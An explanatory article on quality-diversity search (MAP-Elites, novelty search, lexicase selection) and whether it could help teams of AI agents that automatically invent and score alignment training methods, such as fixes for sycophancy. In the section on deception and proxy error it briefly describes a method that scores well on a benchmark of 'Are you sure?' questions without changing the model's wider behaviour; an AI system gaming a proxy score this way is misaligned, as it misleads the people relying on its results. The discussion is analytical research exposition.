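# Quality-diversity search for automated research on alignment methods

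## What quality-diversity search is, and what it means to search for alignment methods

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimization methods that return many good solutions of different kinds, whereas an ordinary optimizer returns only the best one it found. It comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that produces solutions by copying earlier ones, altering the copies and keeping some of them. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, describe the goal as a collection that is as varied as possible, with each member performing as well as its kind allows. Researchers have used the approach to find walking gaits for six-legged robots and images that fool neural networks.

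A similar but newer problem comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. AI agents can now invent, run and score training methods to correct a fault in a language model, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, a team of five agents scored roughly 150 methods per fault. After the first few attempts, each new one can draw on earlier results, and somebody has to choose which ones to use. For example, attempt 80 could refine the best method so far or a weaker method that works on a different principle.

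A language model's harness is the program around it that makes such decisions. The harness also controls what input the model gets and how the budget is spent, but *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to a set of rules for choosing which earlier solutions to expand. Quality-diversity search is one such set of rules.

### What the agents do, and what they are looking for

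An automated alignment researcher, or AAR, is an AI agent that proposes, implements and tests alignment methods with little human direction. The name comes from the AI company Anthropic. In the project that *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes, the company's researchers gave each of nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 a sandbox to work in, a forum for sharing findings, storage for code, and access to a server that scored each idea.

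In the later study by Chen and colleagues, an AAR starts each cycle in a fresh session with a memory file of what it has already tried. It reads a literature survey that other agents compiled beforehand and a leaderboard that ranks every method so far by score. It then searches the web, ranks a few candidate ideas and writes up the top one as a short paper without results. A second model checks the code and rejects it if, for instance, the training data come from a stronger model or from the benchmarks themselves. If the code passes, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and submits it to a separate evaluator. The result goes onto the forum, and the cycle repeats for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop rising.

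For each of three to five benchmarks, Chen and colleagues measure what share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method closes. They combine these shares with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero if any benchmark stays at or below its starting level.

"Alignment method" here means a training objective, a body of data, and the procedure that uses the two to change a model's behaviour. One of the sycophancy methods that Chen and colleagues reproduce makes the three parts easy to see. The target model answers a question, and a stock rebuttal follows ("Are you sure?"). The same model then writes two continuations under contrasting instructions: $y_w$, which holds to the first answer, and $y_l$, which gives in. Those pairs are the data. The objective, a standard one called direct preference optimization, is to lower

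$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the conversation up to and including the rebuttal, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original, $\beta$ is a constant (0.1 here), and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Before training, the two models are identical, both ratios equal 1 and $L$ is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls only as the steadfast answer becomes likelier relative to the submissive one. The procedure is one pass over the pairs at a fixed learning rate, with changes confined to a small set of add-on weights. Change any of these parts and the result is another method,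 which may do better or worse.

### Climbing the score

The obvious way to choose what to build on is to take whatever has scored highest. Objective-only search selects candidates by score alone, and greedy hill-climbing is its simplest form. Gupta and colleagues write the rule as

$$p_t = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{H}_t} S(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_t$ is everything the search has tried by round $t$, $S(x)$ is the score of candidate $x$, and $p_t$ is the parent, the candidate that the language model will alter in the next round. In each round, the language model writes $N$ variations on the parent, the evaluator scores them, and the best candidate to date becomes the next parent. After $T$ rounds the search has made $N \times T$ attempts.

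A search that always builds on the best-scoring method has the advantage of putting every attempt into the most promising method known at the time. But it never builds on the second-best method, however much that method could be improved. This matters most in deceptive problems, where the steps that raise the score lead away from the best solution.

Gupta and colleagues also study looser versions of the rule. In one, the harness draws the parent from the $K$ best candidates. In another, it draws from the whole history with a small probability. Both spread the search out, but neither compares the candidates with one another, so the ten best methods on a leaderboard may well be ten versions of one idea. To prevent that, a search needs a way to tell when two methods differ in kind.

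### The archive, and a run by hand

The behaviour descriptor is the set of measured features that determine which solutions count as different. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gives the example of robot design, where the score might be the robot's speed and the descriptor its height, weight and energy use per metre. The designer wants to know how fast a tall robot can go, not to make the robot as tall as possible. Multi-objective optimization, by contrast, tries to increase or decrease every measured quantity and produces a set of trade-offs.

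The algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced, MAP-Elites, cuts the range of each feature into intervals, so that the features together form a grid of cells. Its archive, the stored set of solutions from which the search picks what to build on, has one place per cell. In outline:

```
start with an empty archive, one place per cell
repeat until the budget runs out:
    if this is one of the first G attempts:
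        x = a new random solution
    else:
        parent = a stored solution, all equally likely
        x = an altered copy of parent
    c = the cell that x's descriptor falls in
    s = the score of x
    if cell c is empty, or s beats the score of its occupant:
        put x in cell c (and drop the old occupant)
return the archive
```

When the solutions are alignment methods, an agent makes an altered copy by reading the parent's code and write-up and proposing a change. The features can be categories instead of numbers. For example, *DéjàQ* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to the problems a language model trains on and uses a grid of categories.

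A small grid of categories for methods against sycophancy could have six cells, defined by two features. One feature is the training objective: imitation (train on good answers), preference (raise good answers relative to bad ones, as in the formula above) or distillation (pull the model towards the output probabilities of a better-behaved version of itself). The other is the source of the data, either public datasets or the model's own outputs. The scores in the table are invented and given as percentages of the gap closed. Candidates 1 and 2 are the random starters, and MAP-Elites draws the parents of the rest. The QD-score column sums the scores in the archive, and the last column shows which candidate a greedy search would build on next.

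| Candidate | Altered copy of | Cell | Score | Effect on the archive | Cells filled | QD-score | Next greedy parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | imitation, public | 6 | enters | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | none | preference, public | 4 | enters | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | imitation, public | 9 | replaces 1 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | preference, own outputs | 7 | enters | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | imitation, public | 8 | none | 3 | 20 | 3 |
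| 6 | 4 | distillation, own outputs | 15 | enters | 4 | 35 | 6 |

Given the same six candidates, both searches finish with candidate 6 as the best, but they build new candidates from different parents. Candidate 6 descends from candidate 4, which descends from candidate 2, the worst of the six. A greedy search would have built its fourth, fifth and sixth attempts on candidate 3, and would have missed distillation unless it found it another way. Candidate 2 is a stepping stone, an intermediate solution from which a better one descends, whatever its own score.

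However, the example relies on lucky draws for MAP-Elites. The archive held two methods at the fourth attempt and three at the sixth, so the chance of drawing candidate 2 and then candidate 4 was only one in six. On the next attempt, the greedy search will certainly build on candidate 6. MAP-Elites has a one in four chance of doing so, and is just as likely to go back to candidate 2, which scored 4. If distillation is the right track, three in four MAP-Elites attempts now go elsewhere.

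How much that matters depends on the evaluation budget. Mouret and Clune allowed 10,000 evaluations in their experiment on small neural networks, and Pugh and colleagues allowed between 250,000 and a million per run in simulated mazes. A team of AARs has about 150. There is some precedent for a budget that small. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a MAP-Elites archive with only 30 candidates per run, which typically filled 15 to 20 cells. That averages two or fewer candidates per filled cell, so candidates can have competed little within cells, and the archive was close to a plain list of distinct candidates.

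Choosing the features is a separate difficulty. Pugh and colleagues want a descriptor to record what a solution does, because solutions that are built differently can behave alike. For an alignment method, that means recording the behavior of the model it produces rather than the training procedure. The six-cell grid above sorts methods by training procedure, which anyone can read from the write-up before training starts, but two methods in different cells might produce indistinguishable models. Sorting by the trained model's behavior would avoid this problem, though it would require training and testing the model first.

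### Coverage, QD-score and idea entropy

Two numbers usually summarize an archive. Coverage is the number of filled cells divided by the number that can be filled. In the example it is 4/6, or 67 per cent, assuming a method can exist in every cell. This assumption is harmless in a toy grid but can fail elsewhere. Mouret and Clune point out that physical laws may rule out a robot of a given height and weight, and one rarely knows beforehand which cells are impossible to fill.

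Coverage takes no account of how good the solutions are. The QD-score, which Pugh and colleagues use as their main measure, does:

$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} Q_i$$

where $t$ is the number of cells and $Q_i$ is the best score in cell $i$, or 0 if the cell is empty. For the finished archive above it is 9 + 4 + 7 + 15 = 35. One of the mazes that Pugh and colleagues used shows how far apart the two measures can be. The grid had 1,024 cells and the highest possible QD-score was 1,024,000. Most runs of one version of MAP-Elites reached between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three runs filled every cell too, which is perfect coverage, but scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, because many of their cells held robots that never got out of the trap around the starting point.

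*GAE* (2026), on evolving programs with a language model, notes that the QD-score can never fall during a run, because a new entry has to beat the occupant of its cell. This holds if no score is negative. A method with a negative score would lower the sum if it were the first to enter its cell, so anyone whose measure allows negative values has to shift or clip it first. The geometric mean that Chen and colleagues use is never negative, so it needs no change. A more serious limitation is that several mediocre methods can add up to a higher QD-score than one good method. The example archive has a QD-score of 35, although its best method scores only 15. A search that found just one method, scoring 30, would have a lower QD-score but would be more useful to anyone who needs a single fix for sycophancy.

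The AAR studies use a different measure. Idea entropy is the Shannon entropy, in bits, of the distribution of proposals over method families:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

with $k$ families and $p_i$ the share of proposals in family $i$; a family with no proposals adds nothing. Suppose that there are eight families and that the last eight proposals divide into four of one family, two of another, and one each of two more. Then

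$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(2) + \tfrac{1}{8}(3) + \tfrac{1}{8}(3) = 1.75 \text{ bits}$$

The maximum for eight families is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, reached when each family has one proposal, and the minimum is 0, when all the proposals belong to one family. If ten of eleven proposals belong to the same family, the value is 0.44 bits.

Entropy figures from different studies are not directly comparable. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's nine-agent project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues sort ideas into eleven families and compute the entropy across the agents working at a given moment. Eleven families would allow up to 3.46 bits, but nine agents can occupy at most nine families, so the maximum is 3.17 bits, and it falls as agents finish. Chen and colleagues instead use a sliding window of consecutive proposals (41 in their main analysis and 11 in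 a smaller one), with seven to ten families depending on the fault. In both studies, a language model assigned the family labels. The entropy does not reflect differences between ideas in the same family, even important ones.

Entropy describes what agents are proposing now, while coverage describes what the search has found and kept. If a team tried all eight families on the first day and worked on only one on the second, its entropy would end at zero, but an archive of its work would have something in every family. Low entropy late in a run is therefore weak evidence of a bad search, since agents that have found something good have good reason to converge on it.

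### Seeding, filtering, and selecting from an archive

People can get variety from a team of agents in at least three ways, which discussions of automated research tend to conflate.

Diverse seeding means starting parallel agents on different ideas, with no later pressure to stay different. Anthropic's researchers did this with their nine AARs. They gave the agents deliberately vague suggestions, telling one to try interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another to try reweighting the training data. After that, the agents could read one another's findings and pursue any idea. The two AAR studies reached different conclusions about whether diverse seeding helps.

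A novelty filter acts later, between the proposal and the training run, and admits a proposal only if a judge finds it sufficiently new. Chen and colleagues tried one on two of their ten faults. A Claude Sonnet 5 judge with web search rated how surprising each proposed method was, on a scale up to 100, and only methods above 60 went on to training. A rejection used up one iteration, but the agent could resubmit as often as it liked. The judge assessed whether a researcher who knew the literature would predictably have come up with the method. Because it compared proposals with published work, five agents could all pass with the same surprising idea. This kind of filter moves a search away from known methods but doesn't by itself make the search more varied. Once admitted, a method competes on score like any other.

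Selection from an archive determines which earlier method serves as the parent of a new one. The archive keeps the best method of each kind, even if it ranks poorly on the leaderboard, and the harness keeps drawing on these methods as parents throughout the run. Of these three mechanisms, only this one is quality-diversity search proper, because it always favours variety and has methods compete on quality within each kind.

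Some systems are harder to classify. The AARs of Chen and colleagues have a forum that holds every earlier result along with its code. The leaderboard ranks the results by score and the agent judges which to extend, so nothing reserves a place for the best method of a less popular kind, as a quality-diversity archive would. OpenEvolve, an open-source program that improves code with a language model, has a MAP-Elites grid, but sources differ on whether it draws parents from that grid. According to Gupta and colleagues, the grid supplies variety among the "inspirations", earlier programs that the model sees alongside the parent, while the parent comes from the top scorers or, occasionally, from the full history. *GAE* describes OpenEvolve as drawing the parent from the MAP-Elites population too. If Gupta and colleagues are right, a result for or against OpenEvolve is only indirectly a result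 about archives.

Wen and colleagues object to any evolutionary selection for this work. They argue that such a search treats each idea as a black box with a score, and might drop a whole line of research because one run failed for a trivial reason that an agent could have found in the training logs and fixed. The objection has more force against a harness that alters programs blindly than against an archive that supplies parents to an AAR. The archive determines only where the agent starts, and the agent can read the parent's logs before deciding what to change.

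### Two reasons for wanting variety

The first reason is that variety may lead to a better single solution. Mouret and Clune expect this from MAP-Elites because a broader search is less likely to get stuck at a local optimum, and because altering a solution from one cell sometimes produces a good solution for a distant cell. Researchers have usually given the same reason for using novelty search, an older, related method that ignores the objective and rewards solutions for differing from earlier ones. Pugh and colleagues complain that this reasoning reduces diversity to a "means to an end".

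The other reason is to have a repertoire of solutions. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, an introduction from LORIA, the French computing laboratory where Mouret works, gives the typical size of a repertoire as a few thousand solutions. A person can choose among them using criteria that weren't part of the score, such as how easy a design is to manufacture. If circumstances change, the repertoire may already contain a solution that suits the new ones.

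A repertoire has a more specific use with alignment methods, because the score is only a proxy for what people want. A method may do well on the benchmarks without changing how the model behaves elsewhere, which is a case of proxy error. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by taking the leading methods on each leaderboard and choosing the one that did best on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This is a choice from a small repertoire, and it can help only to the extent that the leading methods differ, since near-copies of one method will probably pass or fail together.

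The two reasons call for different tests. If the aim is one better method, the test should compare the best score each search reaches with the same number of evaluations or the same money, preferably on benchmarks not used in the search. Coverage and QD-score are irrelevant to that aim. They are relevant if the aim is a repertoire, though a more informative test would be to change the target model or the benchmark and check whether anything in the archive still works. With only 150 attempts, the two aims also conflict. Pugh and colleagues define quality-diversity search as giving every region of the descriptor space equal importance, so attempts that improve the best method of a weak family count as progress for the repertoire, even if they bring the team no closer to a better fix.

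## Novelty search in mazes: when following the objective fails

The idea that variety leads to better single solutions gets much of its credibility from an experiment with a simulated robot in a maze. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) compared a search that favoured robots for getting close to a goal with one that favoured them only for ending up somewhere new. In the harder of two mazes, the search for new places reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, while the search that aimed at the goal reached it in three. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reported the experiment again, with further tests of when the search for new places stops working.

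### Deception

Lehman and Stanley's explanation is deception, a term the computer scientist David Goldberg defined in 1987 while studying genetic algorithms. These algorithms combine pieces of good solutions, so they depend on good pieces adding up to a good whole. In Goldberg's original sense, a problem is deceptive if the small pieces that look best do not combine into the best solution.

*A philosophical essay on life and its connections with genetic algorithms* has a tiny example, known as a trap function. The candidates are strings of four binary digits, and the score depends only on $u$, the number of ones:

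$$S(u) = \begin{cases} 4 & \text{if } u = 4 \\ 3 - u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The best string is 1111, which scores 4, and the second best is 0000, which scores 3. Suppose a greedy search starts at 0110 and changes one digit at a time, always making the change that raises the score most.

| Step | String | Score | Scores one change away | Digits that differ from 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
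| 0 | 0110 | 1 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0100 | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0000 | 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 |

Both steps raise the score but lead away from the answer. At 0000 every possible change lowers the score, so the search stops there. Of the 16 possible starting points, 11 lead to 0000. The other five, 1111 and the four strings with three ones, lead to 1111. With ten such groups of digits in a string, a greedy search from a random start solves all ten about once in 113,000 tries. *A Multifactorial Optimization Paradigm for Linkage Tree Genetic Algorithm* (2020) gives the number of false peaks in a string of $m$ groups as $2^m - 1$, which is 1,023 for ten groups.

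The trap is also deceptive in Goldberg's sense. Strings that start with 0 score 1.5 on average, while strings that start with 1 average 1.125. Fixing the first three digits doesn't help, since strings that start with 000 average 2.5 and those that start with 111 average 2. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) describes fully deceptive problems as those in which all the short building blocks favour the wrong solution.

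Lehman and Stanley use a looser definition, under which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the objective in a reasonable time. Nobody can apply this definition until the search has failed. Taken literally, it also covers problems where the score gives no direction at all, such as a single peak on a flat plain. The narrower definition, under which steps that raise the score lead away from the best solution, at least identifies what went wrong.

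### Two scores for the same robot

A small neural network steers the robot. Its inputs are six rangefinders, which measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions, and four radar sensors, which show the direction of the goal. Its outputs turn the robot and move it forward. Each network gets 400 time steps in the maze and succeeds if the robot finishes within five units of the goal. The search therefore has to find a network that can drive the robot to the goal, which is harder than tracing a route on a map.

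Lehman and Stanley bred these networks with NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts from very simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. They kept NEAT's settings the same throughout and changed only the number it used to pick parents. In the objective-only version, that number was

$$f = b_f - d_g$$

where $d_g$ is the distance from the robot's final position to the goal and $b_f$ is a constant, set to 300 to keep the score positive. In the novelty version, it was the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

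$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

The behaviour descriptor is the robot's final position. Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest final position among the current population of 250 and an archive of earlier robots, and $k$ was 15. A robot entered the archive if its novelty exceeded a threshold, which the program lowered when too few robots qualified and raised when too many did. Each robot also had a 0.1 per cent chance of entry regardless of novelty. The archive records where the search has been but, unlike the archive in MAP-Elites, does not keep the best robot in each place.

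Fitness and novelty can rank robots in opposite orders, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose $k = 3$ and one robot ends in a dead end that many robots reach, 50 units from the goal, with its nearest neighbours 1, 2 and 3 units away. Its fitness is 250 and its novelty is 2. Another robot ends in an empty corridor 180 units from the goal, with its nearest neighbours 30, 40 and 50 units away. Its fitness is only 120, but its novelty is 40. If the corridor leads round to the goal, only selection for novelty favours the robot that found it.

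Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal. In the hard one, the robot had to pass through areas of much lower fitness to reach the goal. Lehman and Stanley allowed 250,000 evaluations per run and added a control in which NEAT chose parents at random.

| Maze | Parents chosen by | Successful runs out of 40 | Average evaluations to a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 | 18,274 |
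| Medium | Closeness to goal | 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Chance | 21 | not reported |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 | 35,109 (successful runs only) |
| Hard | Closeness to goal | 3 | not reported |
| Hard | Chance | 4 | not reported |

The random control is the most informative part of the table. In the medium maze, selecting for closeness clearly beat selecting at random, so the score was useful despite the dead ends, and novelty search was only about three times faster than selecting for closeness. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness did no better than selecting at random. Problems therefore vary in how deceptive they are, and following the score may still solve a moderately deceptive one, though more slowly than novelty search.

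In all of these runs, NEAT also maintained diversity by grouping networks by structure and limiting competition between groups, which gives new designs time to develop. The objective-only search still did poorly, presumably because robots with quite different wiring can get stuck in the same corner. Variety in where the robots went did help, which supports the view of Pugh and colleagues that a descriptor should record what a solution does.

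Two hand-drawn mazes are weak evidence for a general claim, and Lehman and Stanley later generated 360 at random. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) reports ten runs of each search per maze, evolving small programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than either selection for closeness to the goal or random selection. But all three performed worse as the shortest route to the goal grew longer, and none reliably solved more than a few of the mazes where that route exceeded 80 squares.

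In tests with a two-legged walking robot, walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average across 50 runs, against 2.88 for those selected on distance walked. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, against 6.8 for the best one selected on distance. So the advantage is not limited to mazes, although it was much smaller here than in the hard maze.

### How much depends on the descriptor

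The goal and the descriptor are both positions in the maze, so a search that keeps spreading over the floor will eventually come near the goal, even if it isn't rewarded for doing so. Lehman and Stanley explained that they used the robot's final position because the task is to reach a certain location. They considered the comparison fair because both scores depend only on where the robot ends up.

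Objective-only search also uses the robot's final position, but it reduces the two coordinates to one distance, so it can't distinguish between points on a circle around the goal. Lehman and Stanley tested how much this matters by running novelty search with fitness as the descriptor, so that a robot counted as new only if it ended at a new distance from the goal. Success in the hard maze fell from 39 runs out of 40 to 11. This still beat objective-only search, but most of the original advantage was gone. Much of novelty search's advantage therefore came from having a good descriptor rather than from ignoring the objective.

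Precision mattered far less. Dividing the maze into a grid and treating all robots in the same square as identical made a noticeable difference only with the two coarsest grids. Even with 16 squares, novelty search solved the maze, though it needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as before. Recording the robot's position 200 times during a run, which gives a descriptor of 400 numbers, caused no significant loss either. One likely reason is that successive positions are close together and walls limit the possible paths, so there are far fewer than 400 independent ways to differ.

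By contrast, novelty search rarely worked once two of the outer walls were removed. It solved this open version of the hard maze in five runs out of 100, and selection for closeness solved it in two, which is not a significant difference. Outside the maze, a robot can always reach somewhere new by veering off at a slightly different angle, without getting any better at navigating around walls. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) says that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains".

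A large descriptor space, then, is a problem for novelty search when it is full of behaviors that are new and easy to reach but useless. Large spaces also cause a separate problem for grids. According to *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025), each added feature leaves a larger share of a MAP-Elites grid unreachable, and the search then finds fewer of the stepping stones it needs.

The space of alignment methods looks more like the open maze than the closed one. An agent can adjust the weights in a loss function or reword the training data forever, and each variant will be new in some sense, so somebody has to decide which differences count. *Agent Spaces* (2021) makes the general point that exploration in novelty search rests on the practitioner's beliefs, because a person chooses how to measure behaviour. In a maze, those beliefs are easy to get right. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative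 Discovery* (2026) still treats mazes as a representative benchmark, again with the final position as the descriptor.

Novelty search also has no tendency to improve a solution once it has found one, a weakness Lehman and Stanley acknowledge. They suggest passing the most promising results to an ordinary optimizer. They also cite a replication by Mouret, in which novelty alone found solutions fastest but a combination of novelty and fitness found more exact ones.

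### Splitting the score

The objective-only search may have failed partly because it used a single score, and it may have needed several scores rather than a reward for novelty. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (Boldi and Spector, 2023) argues that researchers should therefore compare quality-diversity search with multi-objective search, which can select on several parts of the score separately. In a maze, for example, a robot that matches the goal's horizontal coordinate could become a parent even if its vertical coordinate is far off. Robots that are good at different parts of the task then survive together, without any rule that they must differ. If quality-diversity search still does better, its explicit pursuit of variety explains the advantage.

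The rival they favour is lexicase selection. To choose a parent, it puts the parts of the score in random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on the first part. If several are tied, it keeps the best of those on the next part, and so on. A tie that survives every part is broken at random. The next parent gets a fresh order. Suppose there are three candidates and three parts:

| Candidate | Part A | Part B | Part C | Total |
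|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Q | 9 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| R | 1 | 7 | 0 | 8 |

A greedy search would always pick P. Lexicase picks Q whenever A comes first and R whenever B does. If C comes first, P and Q tie, and the next part decides between them. Over the six possible orders, lexicase picks Q three times, R twice and P once, so R is twice as likely as P to become a parent even though its total is half of P's.

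The example also shows a drawback, since a good all-rounder can lose to specialists. The effect is stronger when scores are finely graded, because exact ties are rare and the first part drawn usually decides the selection. *DALex* (2024) describes a common remedy, epsilon-lexicase, which lets nearly tied candidates advance to the next part.

*Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) tests the argument by comparing lexicase with MAP-Elites. Both searches got the same number of evaluations, altered candidates in the same way, and were run ten times. One task was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares of the board exactly once. The score was the number of squares visited before the knight broke a rule. The problem is deceptive because a tour of 63 squares may have little in common with a complete one. Lexicase used separate counts of the visited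 squares in each of 4, 16 or 64 regions of the board, while MAP-Elites used the knight's last square as the descriptor. Lexicase with 16 or 64 regions found longer tours than MAP-Elites.

The other task was a deceptive robot maze, where the score at each time step was the progress towards the goal. The sum of these scores is the overall reduction in distance to the goal, much like Lehman and Stanley's fitness. Boldi and colleagues instead summed the scores separately for each region of the maze. Selection on the undivided score never overcame the deception. MAP-Elites and every version with a divided score did, but lexicase did so sooner. Lexicase also achieved a higher QD-score than MAP-Elites, which is surprising because MAP-Elites, unlike lexicase, is designed to fill its archive with good solutions.

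Boldi and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with the score split by time period instead of by region, so that each part covered one stretch of the run and contained no explicit location. On the deceptive maze, this worked about as well. The result is a good answer to the objection that dividing the maze into regions indirectly supplies a descriptor. The regional scores do depend on where the robot has been throughout the run, whereas MAP-Elites used only where it stopped.

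It worked less well when the task was to reach as many parts of the maze as possible while using little energy. Lexicase with 64 regions still beat MAP-Elites on QD-score there, but dividing by time could leave much of the maze unexplored. The researchers conclude that quality-diversity methods generally explore better when a problem isn't deceptive. The case for using an archive is therefore clearer when the goal is a repertoire than when it is one good solution.

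These results come from ten runs per method on small problems, against a basic version of MAP-Elites and without novelty search. Lehman and Stanley had also warned that splitting an objective can make a problem harder as well as easier. Even so, the experiments weaken the usual inference from the maze, because beating a search that uses only a total score doesn't show that an archive was necessary. A fair test on alignment methods would need to include a competing search that uses the separate benchmark scores.

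### Deception and proxy error

The discussion so far assumes that the highest-scoring solution is the one we want. This holds in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, where no position scores higher than the goal and the distance score is unreliable only as a guide to the route. Proxy error is a different problem, in which the top-scoring solution may not be what anyone wanted.

Exhaustive search can be used to distinguish a deceptive score from one that measures the wrong thing. Scoring all 16 strings in the trap function removes the deception, because 1111 gets the highest score. If the score measures the wrong thing, the wrong string will win even when every string is scored, and a better search method will only find that string sooner.

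Novelty search is no exception, although it ignores the objective when it picks parents. Lehman and Stanley still had to check each robot against the goal to know when to stop. If they had entered the wrong coordinates for the goal, the robots might well have visited the right place, but the program would have reported success somewhere else. Mistakes like this are common in evolutionary computation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al.) compares them to stories in which a genie grants a wish too literally.

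Sycophancy could involve both faults. A method might lower the benchmark score at first and outscore all others only after a later refinement, and an archive could keep it in the meantime. Another method might train the model to repeat its first answer whenever a user asks "Are you sure?". It could score very well on a benchmark made of such questions, yet leave the model just as likely to praise a bad poem. MAP-Elites would not remove this method, because the same benchmark determines which method is kept in each cell.

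## MAP-Elites on robots: what the archive gained and what it cost

MAP-Elites keeps the best solution found in each cell of a grid. It became well known through *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015), which used it to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries such as a missing leg. This problem called for thousands of solutions, rather than the single one that was enough for the robot in the maze, because nobody could say beforehand which one the robot would need.

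### Thirteen thousand ways to walk

Thirty-six numbers control the robot's gait, six for each leg, and each number can take 21 values. The score is how far the robot walks in five seconds. The behaviour descriptor is the share of time that each leg spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives $5^6$ = 15,625 cells. The archive can therefore keep gaits that hardly use the middle left leg, which are useful to a robot that has lost that leg, even though the simulated robot was undamaged.

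The search began with 400 random controllers and then made new ones by copying those it had stored. Each number in a copy had a 5 per cent chance of changing to a random value, so nearly one copy in six was identical to its parent. After 40 million evaluations, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, about 13,000 cells contained a gait.

With 20 million evaluations each, MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 cells and found a best gait of 0.40 metres per second, while random sampling filled about 8,600 cells and found a best gait of 0.21 metres per second. MAP-Elites had already filled 10,670 cells after the first million evaluations, so most of the later work went into improving gaits in cells that already had one.

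### Finding a gait that still works

The simulated speeds are wrong for a damaged robot, and testing 13,000 gaits at eight seconds each would take more than a day. The robot instead uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to a few tests and uses the model to choose the next one. At first, the predicted speed of every gait is its speed in the archive. The robot tries the gait with the best prediction, measures its real speed and corrects the predictions for similar gaits. After one test, of gait $a$, the prediction for gait $x$ is approximately

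$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x,a)\,\bigl(m(a) - P(a)\bigr)$$

where $P$ is the speed in simulation, $m(a)$ is the measured speed, and $k$ is a similarity that falls from 1 for identical descriptors towards 0 for very different ones. The full formula also allows for measurement noise and combines the results of several tests. With the settings that Cully and colleagues chose, $k$ is 0.75 for two gaits that differ by 0.25 on one leg, and 0.06 for two that differ by 0.5 on four legs. The speeds in this example are invented:

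| Gait | Difference from A | Prediction before the test | Prediction after A manages only 0.08 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.25 on one leg | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.5 on four legs | 0.33 | 0.31 |

B was the second fastest gait in simulation, but it is so similar to A that it will probably fail too, so the robot tries C next. The actual rule adds a small bonus for uncertainty, which also favours C here. The robot stops when a tested gait reaches 90 per cent of the best speed predicted for any gait.

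A standard hand-designed gait moved the physical robot at 0.24 metres per second with all six legs intact, but at only 0.03 to 0.05 with a shortened leg, an unpowered leg, a missing leg or two missing legs. After adaptation, the median speeds in those four conditions were 0.24, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.17. Recovery typically took 66 seconds and eight trials.

The hand-designed gait cannot adapt at all, so beating it is not much of a test. A more useful comparison, in simulation, removed each of the six legs in turn and replaced parts of the method:

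| How the damaged robot searches | Median speed after 17 trials (m/s) | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, Bayesian optimization, simulated speeds as first predictions | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Archive, gaits drawn at random | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Archive, Bayesian optimization without the simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Archive, policy gradient (a local search) | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| No archive, Bayesian optimization on the 36 numbers | 0.04 | 0.08 |
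| No archive, policy gradient on the 36 numbers | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Most of the benefit came from the archive. Even drawing gaits from it at random was about five times as good as the best search without one. But building the archive took 40 million simulated evaluations, and the searches without an archive got none. That is reasonable if only trials on the damaged robot count toward the budget, but it means the experiment did not compare the methods at a matched total budget. Cully and colleagues also did not give an objective-only search 40 million simulated evaluations and let the robot choose from the good gaits that search found along the way. The study shows that a varied stock of good gaits is valuable after damage, but leaves open how much worse a stock from an ordinary optimizer would be.

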